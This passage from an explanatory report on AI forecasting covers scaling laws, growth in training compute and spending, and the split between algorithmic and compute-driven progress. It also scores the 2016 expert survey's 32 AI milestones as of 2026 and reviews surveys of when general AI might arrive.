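L is the average loss per token, and C is the computing power that goes into training, assuming the developers divide it well between a bigger network and more text. The unit is the petaflop/s-day, which is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day. In this unit the constant C₀ is about 310 million. The formula gives these predictions:

| Computing power (petaflop/s-days) | Loss | Perplexity |
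|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 14.3 |
| 10 | 2.37 | 10.7 |
| 100 | 2.11 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 6.6 |

Each tenfold increase in computing power lowers the loss by 11%, so halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much.

The trends held across a more than ten-million-fold range, but Kaplan and colleagues knew this couldn't continue forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. They guessed that the formula would fail at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computing, give or take a factor of ten.

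Kaplan's team also made an expensive mistake by advising developers to spend most of any extra computing power on bigger networks, and suggested that "big models may be more important than big data". Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the computing power, Kaplan's team would have made the network about 5.5 times as big and used 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann's team would have multiplied both by about 3.2.

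One cause of the error was the schedule for the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. Most of their models were also much smaller.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their version by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It clearly beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which used the same amount of computing power but had 280 billion weights and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The new rule of thumb was about 20 tokens per weight, while GPT-3 had used fewer than two.

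Developers now often train models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but ignores the cost of running the model afterwards. A company with millions of users can save money by training a smaller model for longer.

### What the laws leave out

Scaling laws can predict loss very well. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss from smaller models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The prediction was highly accurate, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), and few other forecasts in AI have been as precise.

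But the loss, like perplexity, doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Suppose one token in 10,000 requires multiplication, and a model learns to multiply, so its loss on those tokens falls from 4 to 0. Its average loss falls by only 0.0004, which is too small to notice beside the drop of 0.2 or more that a tenfold increase in computing power brings.

Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that a smooth fall in loss may not show which abilities a model will gain. They compared the loss to the total size of an economy, which can grow smoothly without indicating which technologies will drive the growth. A laboratory planning a training run costing many millions of dollars could therefore predict roughly what loss it would reach, but not whether the model could do a particular job. Turning a scaling law into a milestone forecast requires working out separately how performance on the task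 depends on the loss, usually by testing existing models.

### Computing power and spending since 2017

In OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez measured the growth that Sutskever had noticed. They estimated that the computing power used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between the 2012 ImageNet winner and AlphaGo Zero, or about tenfold a year. Better chips contributed, but the growth came mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. The largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy, so there was room to spend more.

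Some people took this trend as a reason to expect very capable AI sooner. Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* pointed out that the same data could support the opposite view. If recent progress had depended on using ten times as much computing power every year, progress might slow down once nobody could afford the next increase.

Growth did slow, but it remained very fast. *Trends in AI* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives a rate of fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models, or about 10,000-fold in total. At Sutskever's rate of tenfold a year, that increase would have taken four years instead of nearly six.

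He was much further off about the cause. He expected faster hardware, but the computation a dollar of AI chips buys has grown by only 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a 10,000-fold improvement takes 23 years. The cost of training a leading model has risen 3.5-fold a year. Together, these rates imply that training computation grows about fivefold a year, mostly from higher spending and the rest from cheaper computation.

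This probably also explains why Sutskever's estimate for AGI was too low. If $10 billion had bought 10,000 times as much computing power in 2021 as in 2017, it might have been enough for everything companies have done since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Some of this pays for serving customers, which Sutskever wasn't counting, and a laboratory that knew exactly what to build could spend less. But the industry has spent far more than $10 billion, and people still disagree about whether it is close to AGI. Musk's "billions per year" was the better forecast of what it would cost to compete.

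The request for 5,000 GPUs now looks tiny. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, is far faster than any chip OpenAI could have bought in 2017.

### The bitter lesson

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* is the best-known argument that computing power matters most in the long run. It draws on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, building in researchers' own knowledge helped at first, but progress then stalled and methods based on search or learning did better. Sutton called the lesson bitter because researchers enjoy putting their understanding into a machine and don't like to see it become unnecessary.

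In language, large trained networks have mostly outperformed systems built on hand-coded knowledge, including in the Winograd challenge, the Japanese entrance exams and eventually the Alexa Prize. Details of network design have also mattered less than one might expect. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of a Transformer's width to its depth by a factor of 40 and found only a slight effect on the loss when the number of weights stayed the same. Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale".

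Sutton's essay argued for algorithms that keep improving as computers get faster. People still have to invent those algorithms, though the essay is easy to misread as a claim that algorithms don't matter.

### The case for algorithms and data

The Transformer came from a small experiment. OpenAI estimated that the work in the original paper took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, nearly 900 times less than Google's earlier translation system. The paper came out in the same month that Sutskever credited big experiments with 95% of progress. Researchers could invent the Transformer without a huge cluster, but they needed one to find out how much it could do. Many other ideas look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5.

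Researchers usually measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing power a newer method needs to reach the same result. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that AlphaZero needed an eighth as much computing power to match AlphaGo Zero a year later. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for the same performance halved about every eight months. It attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to more computing power and data, and 5–40% to better algorithms. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found a more even split, with 25–70% of the gains coming from algorithms and 30–55% from computing power. This is fairly close to the equal weight the 2016 respondents gave them.

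Anson Ho, one of the lead authors of the 2024 study, has since become less confident in its method. It assumed that every laboratory had equally good algorithms at any given time, which he calls "clearly false". In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), his best guess is that better algorithms and data together now cut the computing power needed for a given ability tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. That range is too wide to settle which input matters more. If computing power grows fivefold a year, its share of the combined growth, counted in doublings, would be:

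| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Share due to more computing power |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 70% |
| 3-fold (the 2024 study) | 59% |
| 10-fold (Ho's best guess) | 41% |
| 50-fold | 29% |

Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he admits that he offers little detailed evidence. Developers once trained models on almost unfiltered web pages. Now they clean the text, choose the mixture carefully and add text generated by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the training computation. But the 3% excludes the computation used to train the larger model, so some of the gain from better data comes from computing power used earlier.

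In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains in efficiency. They removed modern improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements made less than a twofold difference, and all of them together made less than a tenfold difference, far short of the 22,000-fold gain that earlier work implied for 2012 to 2023.

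They suggest this is because the most important inventions help more at larger scale. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks of 2016, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending these trends to the largest models of 2023, they attributed 88% of the gains they could account for, again counted in doublings, to the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction.

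Baidu's researchers concluded in 2017 that a better model design lowers the error but doesn't make it fall faster with scale. For language, though, they compared LSTMs only with another kind of recurrent network. Anyone who relied on their result would have underestimated the Transformer, which had been published six months earlier.

Gundlach and colleagues' own result also calls for caution, because their largest models had 29 million weights and they extended the trends to training runs about 100,000 times bigger. If they are right, progress can't be cleanly divided between computing power and algorithms. A Transformer would be only a modest improvement over an LSTM for someone with a small computer, but a laboratory that spent billions on LSTMs would waste most of the money. The 2016 respondents' two answers of 50% would then be reasonable.

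None of these estimates fully covers what happens after pretraining. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models brought as big an improvement as the Transformer on at least some tests. GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model. A forecaster who looked only at training computation would have expected GPT-5 to be worse than GPT-4.5.

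## The 2016 survey's 32 milestones, scored after ten years

Most of the forecasts discussed so far came from people who were building or selling the technology. In 2016, AI Impacts, a group that studies how well people predict AI, worked with several academic colleagues to ask a much wider range of researchers to make forecasts about 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems. The ten-year forecasts reached their deadline in mid-2026.

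### How the survey worked

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of these, 352 (about 21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The invitation did not mention the subject, which made it less likely that only people with strong views about AI's future would answer.

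Each respondent considered four of the 32 tasks, chosen at random, so 24 to 52 people answered for each task. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not any of them wanted to.

Half of the respondents were asked how likely each task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. A consistent person would give matching answers to both questions, but the two groups often disagreed. For example, one task was to beat human novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. The median answer implied a 90% chance within ten years in the group asked for years, but only a 40% chance in the group asked for probabilities.

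This happened with other tasks too. In the medians that AI Impacts published, respondents who named years gave 28 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance within a decade, while those who named probabilities did so for only 16. Grace and colleagues averaged the two sets of answers and concluded that researchers expected 20. Any claim about what "the experts" predicted for 2026 therefore depends on which of these figures it uses.

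The answers given as probabilities are easier to score because they state the chance that a task would be feasible at exactly ten years. The median answers add up to 12.9, which implied that about 13 tasks would be feasible by mid-2026.

### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the forecast probability of an event, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better.

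If a forecaster gives a task a 5% chance and it happens, the penalty is (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90. If a forecaster gives a task a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the penalty is (0.90 − 0)², or 0.81. Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, a few confident mistakes can outweigh many small ones.

A person who knows nothing can answer 50% to every question and score exactly 0.25, so a useful forecaster should score lower than that. Even a perfect judge of probabilities will not score zero, because some events really are uncertain. If each of the survey's ten-year probabilities had been exactly right, the expected score would have been 0.20, only 0.05 better than answering 50% every time.

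### The first scoring, in 2023

Patrick Levermore scored the survey early, in March 2023, for AI Impacts. He used the answers given as years to work out what respondents had predicted for about five and a half years after the survey. He then looked for public evidence that an AI system had done each task by February 2023, which allowed a laboratory another year to do the work.

Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. AI Impacts first published the score as 0.19, but he then changed his verdicts on two tasks, winning at StarCraft II and explaining a program's moves in a game.

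He also tested whether different forecasts would have done better. The score would have been 0.27 if every date had been 1.5 times as far away, and 0.29 if every date had been 1.5 times closer. When he randomly reassigned the forecasts among the tasks, the score rose to 0.31. He took this as a sign that researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first, although he tried only one random assignment.

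AI was ahead of the forecasts in writing text and code, and behind in games and robotics. Overall, he thought the experts had done a fairly good job, but he warned that it was probably too early to tell.

### All 32 tasks after ten years

The 2026 verdicts below are new judgments made for this comparison, and others could reasonably disagree with several of them. A milestone is "disputed" if a top laboratory could probably have done the task but no public result matches the task's wording, which would satisfy a lenient reader but not a strict one. Results from the second half of 2026 can count, because a laboratory that finished in October could have started in June.

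| Task | Forecast chance within ten years | Levermore, February 2023 | Verdict, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Games** | | | |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players on new levels | 90% | No | Disputed |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, from video of the screen | 70% | No | Disputed |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 70% | Yes | Met |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | No | Met |
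| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' practice | 40% | No | Disputed |
| Play a random computer game like a novice within 10 minutes | 25% | No | Not met |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 10% | No | Not met |
| **Robots** | | | |
| Assemble any Lego set | 57.5% | No | Not met |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 55% | No | Not met |
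| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km on two legs | 30% | No | Met |
| **Language** | | | |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 50% | No | Met |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 50% | Yes | Met |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 50% | Yes | Met |
| Do telephone banking as well as a person | 40% | No | Disputed |
| Give good answers to questions with no settled answer | 40% | Yes | Met |
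| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 30% | No | Disputed |
| Explain a game-playing program's moves to a layman | 30% | Yes | Met |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 25% | No | Met |
| Translate a newly discovered language from one bilingual document | 20% | No | Disputed |
| Write a New York Times best-seller | 1% | No | Not met |
| **Mathematics** | | | |
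| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 5% | No | Met |
| Find and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 5% | No | Disputed |
| **Other tasks** | | | |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 65% | Yes | Met |
| Produce a song that passes for a particular artist's | 60% | No | Disputed |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects into classes | 50% | Yes | Met |
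| Turn a short video into a view from a new angle | 50% | Yes | Met |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | No | Met |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than those in training | 50% | Yes | Met |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 50% | Yes | Met |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 27.5% | No | Disputed |
| Recognise an object after seeing one picture of it | 25% | No | Disputed |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 20% | No | Disputed |

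That makes 16 tasks met, 11 disputed and 5 not met. Levermore had rejected six of the met tasks in 2023. The school essay task was met almost immediately. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had earned the top grade in Advanced Placement US History, an American exam that includes essays. Grace had already concluded in 2020 that the Atari task was probably feasible, though Levermore disagreed, so the verdict on it does not reflect new progress.

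Writing Python code was the milestone AI met most clearly. It required only short programs, such as one that sorts a list, and AI agents now rewrite programs with hundreds of thousands of lines. Researchers had given the milestone a 50% chance, the same as amateur-level translation.

Running is the only one of the three robot tasks that AI has clearly managed, though researchers thought it the least likely. The winner of the 2026 Beijing half-marathon for robots averaged a pace that would cover 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, and no person has run that distance in under 12 and a half. Assembling Lego and folding laundry both require hands that can handle small or floppy objects. Robots can fold clothes, but it is much harder to match a shop worker's speed on a basket of assorted clothes, and no public demonstration has convincingly shown a robot doing so.

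Several disputes depend on the exact wording of the milestone. AlphaStar did not reliably beat the best StarCraft II players, and it got its information from the game's software instead of from video. For the new-language task, OpenAI's speech system Whisper learned from audio and matching text on the web, which is similar to learning from subtitled films, but it did not learn from films alone. Telephone banking had to annoy customers no more than human staff do, and whether it meets that standard depends on which customers one asks.

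Other tasks have become hard to test because the models' training data already covers what they were supposed to learn during the test. The survey's example of a new object was a platypus, and any current model has been trained on thousands of platypus pictures. A model trained on physics textbooks can write down Newton's laws without doing any experiments in the virtual world.

Songs are hard to score for a different reason, because reaching the Top 40 depends on an artist's fame and marketing as well as the song. In November 2025 a song by Breaking Rust, an AI act, topped a Billboard chart of country downloads, but that took only a few thousand sales, and a Top 40 hit needs far more listeners. Fame and marketing also affect which novels become best sellers. Without a well-documented case of an AI-written book on the New York Times list, the fairest verdict is that AI has not met that milestone,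 although it requires only a book good enough to make the list, not one that has made it.

### Mathematics

Researchers were most wrong about mathematics. They gave AI a 5% chance of matching the best human entrants in the Putnam competition by 2026, and those who answered in years thought it would take 35 years for that chance to reach 50%.

The Putnam is a six-hour exam for North American undergraduates, with 12 problems worth 10 points each. On 6 December 2025, 4,335 students took it. The top score was 110 out of 120, and the median was 2, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026).

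Three AI systems have solved all 12 of those problems, writing their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One of them, AxiomProver, had solved 8 by the time the exam ended and finished the other 4 over the following days, according to Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025*. Under the exam's time limit, it would have scored about 80 points, well short of the winner. But the survey's wording sets no time limit, and its definition allowed a laboratory up to a year.

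Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, show how much depends on the program around the language model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none of the 12 problems when it had to write a whole Lean proof in one go, even with 128 attempts at each. The same model solved all 12 inside a program that works like this:

1. The model writes an informal argument, then translates it into Lean. The Lean software checks it and reports any errors, and the model tries to correct them.
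2. If that fails, the model proposes several smaller statements, called lemmas, and writes a proof of the original statement that takes the lemmas for granted. Lean checks that this outline holds together.
3. The model reviews the lemmas to judge whether they are really easier than the original problem. If they aren't, it looks for another plan.
4. It then treats each lemma as a new problem. It stores every lemma it proves, so that it can use it again elsewhere.

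Respondents in 2016 knew that computers could check proofs. They evidently did not expect a machine that could come up with plausible ones.

The pattern was the same in school-level competitions. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A model from the Chinese company RedNote got full marks in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*).

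The other mathematical task was to "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems that top journals would publish. Researchers gave this a 5% chance too, and those who answered in years gave it even odds of happening within 50 years. By April 2026 AxiomProver had settled at least one open conjecture in algebra, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026). But AI could hardly be said to do this "routinely" when the ten years ran out. In June a group of mathematicians published the results of First Proof, a test of ten research-level problems. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best AI system solved six or seven, depending on how strictly the graders treated small flaws, and that the models also produced a lot of worthless material.

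Stronger results followed within months. By September OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe fluids. In Brumfiel's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians said the solution had not taught them much. OpenAI had also given its model about 4,000 open problems, and on 6 October it released 722 papers, sorted into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

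Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release's 372 results in *On mass-produced math*. About 63% solve a problem completely and another 27% solve special cases. 42% have a complete proof in Lean. OpenAI had already withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at this level. On average, a result took about three hours of the computing that a ChatGPT Pro subscriber gets, which they very roughly estimate costs $100 to $1,000.

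Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said of one of these proofs, "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal," referring to the best-known prize in mathematics (The New York Times, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). Roman Sauer recognised an unusual technique of his own in the solutions to two unrelated problems, which he called "deeply creative" (Proofs and Prompts, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*, 2026). Another result slightly improves the theoretical speed limit for the Fourier transform, a basic calculation in signal processing. Aaronson did not expect anyone to use that method soon, but thought that people who understood the ideas in the papers could do many new things with them (*The Mathocalypse*, 2026).

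The survey's wording also requires the machine to generate the theorems it proves, but people chose the 4,000 problems. A strict reader can therefore say that AI has not done the task, since choosing a question worth answering is a large part of a mathematician's skill. A lenient reader can reply that a system that proves hundreds of open conjectures could surely propose some new ones, and that it constantly invents lemmas. This is the only reason the table lists the verdict as "disputed". Most people who answered 5% presumably doubted that a machine could find the proofs, and they were wrong about that.

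### What the forecasts score

If all 11 disputed tasks count as failures, AI has done 16 tasks and the median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26. If they all count as successes, AI has done 27 and the score is 0.33. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, which is at least as good as the median forecasts in either case.

The lenient score is worse because researchers had given most of the disputed tasks less than a 50% chance. The theorem question scores 0.0025 on the strict reading and 0.90 on the lenient one, and the Putnam question scores 0.90 on both. Leaving out these two mathematical tasks improves the strict score to 0.25 and the lenient score to 0.30.

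The strict and lenient readers each apply one standard to every milestone, but a sensible person might be lenient about Angry Birds and strict about theorems. The researchers would score 0.21, the same as in 2023, if every dispute went in their favour, and 0.38 if every dispute went against them.

The forecasts still do poorly when the answers given as years are used. Under Levermore's method, which rounds probabilities down to 10%, 50% or 90%, those answers imply about 18 feasible tasks by 2026. They score 0.30 on the strict reading and 0.25 on the lenient one. These respondents did better on the lenient reading because they expected faster progress.

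The researchers did have some sense of which tasks were easier. On the strict reading, they had given an average of 45% to the tasks that AI went on to do and 36% to the rest. That is a small difference, and the averages for each kind of task show why:

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Average forecast | Done, strict reading | Done, lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 7 | 51% | 2 | 5 |
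| Robots | 3 | 47.5% | 1 | 1 |
| Language | 10 | 34% | 6 | 9 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 5% | 1 | 2 |
| Other | 10 | 45% | 6 | 10 |

The surveyed researchers expected the most from games and robots, less from language and almost nothing from mathematics. On the strict reading, the order was close to the reverse. Games also did well on the lenient reading, but language and mathematics still did better. This fits the order in which the field turned its attention to these areas. In the months before the survey, DeepMind's Atari and Go programs were among the field's most impressive results, while chatbots were making basic errors such as saying that spiders have three legs. Researchers seem to have assumed that the areas progressing fastest would continue to do so.

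Text and code are therefore still ahead of the forecasts and robots still behind, as Levermore found in 2023. But it was probably a mistake to be reassured by his overall score, which looked right partly because unexpectedly fast progress on language had offset slow progress on games. Language models have since continued to improve, including at mathematics.

### How much the score can bear

Some low marks may reflect a lack of interest rather than ability. The survey's most confident forecast, at 90%, was for Angry Birds, in which players fling birds at towers of blocks. Like the Atari games, it looks well suited to reinforcement learning, and nothing happens until the player shoots, so a leading laboratory could probably have solved it in a year. None seems to have made a serious effort, perhaps because success would no longer be impressive. Respondents were told to ignore whether laboratories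 would choose to attempt a task, so the lenient verdict is fairer here, and it improves the strict score by 0.025.

The same excuse is weaker for Go. The survey estimated that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life, while AlphaGo Zero learned by playing five million. To meet the milestone, a program would have to learn from about a hundredth as many games, and the past decade's methods have not been good at learning from limited data. Researchers gave the milestone only a 10% chance, which looks like one of their better forecasts.

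Loose wording affects the count of successes more than the score. Nine of the 32 forecasts were exactly 50%, and each of those gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the task happened. The penalty for reading aloud, for example, is the same whether or not the speech has to fool every expert listener. The verdict on laundry also matters little, because a forecast of 55% gets a penalty of 0.30 if robots fail and 0.20 if they succeed. Verdicts matter most for tasks with extreme forecasts. Deciding that AI could write a best-seller, which the researchers gave a 1% chance, would worsen their overall score by 0.03.

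Thirty-two tasks is also a small sample. If the probabilities had been right and the tasks independent, the number done would typically have been within about 2.5 of the expected 12.9. The strict count of 16 is only slightly outside that range and could easily be luck, but the lenient count of 27 is so far outside it that luck is hard to accept as the explanation.

But the tasks were not independent, which weakens both conclusions. The rise of large language models decided the outcome for the essay, the translation, the Python code and all three kinds of question, and the same models were behind the results in mathematics. Researchers in effect made one mistake, misjudging whether language technology would advance rapidly, and it was counted many times. The mistake still counts heavily against them because it concerned the most important development of the decade, but it doesn't show that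 they would make a similar mistake about something else.

A median also doesn't show how much people disagreed. Suppose five people give a task chances of 10%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 90%. If the task happens, the median of 50% has a squared error of 0.25, while the five individual forecasts have an average squared error of 0.38. The median can therefore look more accurate than the individual forecasts were on average, though some individuals may have done much better than the median. Only 24 people answered the StarCraft question, split between its two forms, so the 70% forecast rests on about a dozen people, and a few different replies could have moved it a lot.

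These objections don't change the ranking of the tasks much. However one scores the tasks, the 5% forecast for the Putnam competition was far too low and the 25% forecast for a school essay was too low, while robots still can't build whatever Lego set they are given.

### One forecaster's record

Miles Brundage's predictions for 2017 are a useful comparison because they cover some of the same things over a single year. He gave himself a Brier score of 0.22, but that includes a secondary forecast he had decided not to count. Without it, the score is 0.21. Both scores include one very easy forecast, a 95% chance that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017.

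Brundage's wrong forecasts were all too optimistic. For example, he gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved by the end of 2017, but it still struggled with accents and background noise. The survey's respondents more sensibly gave a similar task a 65% chance within ten years. Brundage also gave a 50% chance that a program would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018, and AlphaStar beat two that December.

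Brundage did best when he extended a trend on a graph. In the spring of 2016 he plotted the best programs' median score across dozens of Atari games and predicted that it would reach 190–250% of a professional tester's by the end of the year. Two new results then landed near the bottom and the top of that range. He did worst when he relied on a few enthusiastic experts or on how fashionable a subject was. Transfer learning was fashionable in 2016, and he later decided that people had been working on it because it was hard.

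He mentioned an old saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. His own one-year forecasts were too optimistic and the survey's ten-year forecasts for language and mathematics were too pessimistic, which fits the saying. The robotics forecasts don't fit, because researchers were too optimistic about assembling Lego and folding laundry even over ten years.

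Brundage's method would not have helped much with the survey's worst forecasts. He could extend the Atari trend because researchers had been publishing comparable scores for years. In 2016 nobody could plot a similar trend for neural networks writing history essays or proving new theorems, because they could not yet do either.

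## Forecast dates for general AI

The researchers who predicted in 2016 when AI would assemble Lego sets and write school essays also predicted when general AI would arrive. Most of the dates they gave for general AI are still decades away, so we can't yet judge their accuracy. But we can already see how people arrived at these dates, and how easily a different question or a new product changed them.

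### What the surveys found

In 2012–13 Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They defined HLMI as a machine that could match a typical person at most jobs. In 2016 Grace and colleagues set a higher standard by requiring a machine that could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In early 2017 Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition and asked the same question of 200 AI researchers, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of the news website The Conversation (*Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, 2017).

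| Who answered | What the machine must do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13, everyone | Most jobs | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| 2012–13, most-cited authors | Most jobs | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2016, asked about all tasks | Every task | 2031 | 2056 | 2116 |
| 2016, asked about all jobs | Every job | 2066 | 2106 | 2216 |
| 2017, AI researchers | Most jobs | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
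| 2017, news readers | Most jobs | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

All of these are medians, and the 2016 figures come from the respondents who named years.

People at two conferences on general AI strongly influenced the 2012–13 survey's date of 2040. They gave 72 of the 170 responses, and their median was 2040. The medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. People who work on general AI tend to expect it sooner. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* corrects an earlier count of public predictions. In the corrected count, 54% of predictions by general AI researchers were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers.

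The definitions seem to have made surprisingly little difference. Walsh's AI researchers were forecasting a less capable machine than the 2016 respondents were, so their date should have been earlier, but it was about five years later.

Surveyed researchers have often expected general AI to take more than 20 years, despite the old joke that it is always 20 years away. Müller and Bostrom cite a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in which more than twice as many expected adult-level machine intelligence to take 50 years or more as expected it within 20. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would.

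### Two answers that can't both be right

Jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person can also do every job. The date for all jobs therefore can't be later than the date for all tasks. Yet in 2016 the median answer was 40 years for all tasks and 90 years for all jobs. Grace and colleagues published combined forecasts, averaged over everyone's answers, of 45 and 122 years.

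Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves. But because the survey assigned the questions at random, the two groups should have held similar beliefs.

One likely cause of the gap is what respondents had just been thinking about. Before the question about all jobs, they gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an existing job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone picturing a very clever machine. When the same gap appeared in later surveys, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues wrote in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they did not know the reason. They noted that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science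 would continue without major disruption, though this seems unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 years.

The form of the question mattered too. As with the milestones, half of the respondents named years and half named probabilities. AI Impacts published the medians:

| What AI can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance by a given date |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver's job | 10 | 50% in 10 years |
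| Surgeon's job | 30 | 50% in 50 years |
| AI researcher's job | 50 | 10% in 50 years |
| Every job | 90 | 3% in 50 years |
| Every task | 40 | 30% in 40 years |

The two halves agreed exactly about truck drivers. In 2016 people could see self-driving cars on the road, which gave them some basis for an estimate. The two halves disagreed widely about AI researchers, although they should have known more about automating AI research than about any other job. People seem to have had real expectations about the next decade or so, and to have made up an answer on the spot for anything much later.

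Forecasts also varied by where respondents took their first degree. The combined forecast for all tasks was 30 years among those who studied in Asia and 74 years among those who studied in North America. Seniority and citations made no clear difference. Respondents did not realise how much they disagreed, and more than half thought their own date differed "not much" from the typical researcher's.

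A headline such as "experts expect human-level AI in 2061" gives a false impression of precision, because the choice of question could change the date by 50 years or more. In later surveys, the date never shifted that much in response to events.

### Legg, Karnofsky and the sceptics

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has kept to almost the same date for longer than nearly anyone. In December 2009, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025 for ten years. He still considered 2025 the most likely year, but his mean estimate was 2028, and he was 90% sure that it would come between 2018 and 2036. He added that when it did come, sceptics would deny it.

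The researcher Carl Shulman objected in a comment on the post that 90% confidence in an 18-year window needed a good explanation of why other well-informed people disagreed. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, for one, disagreed strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." In 2011 Legg gave a wider range: a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

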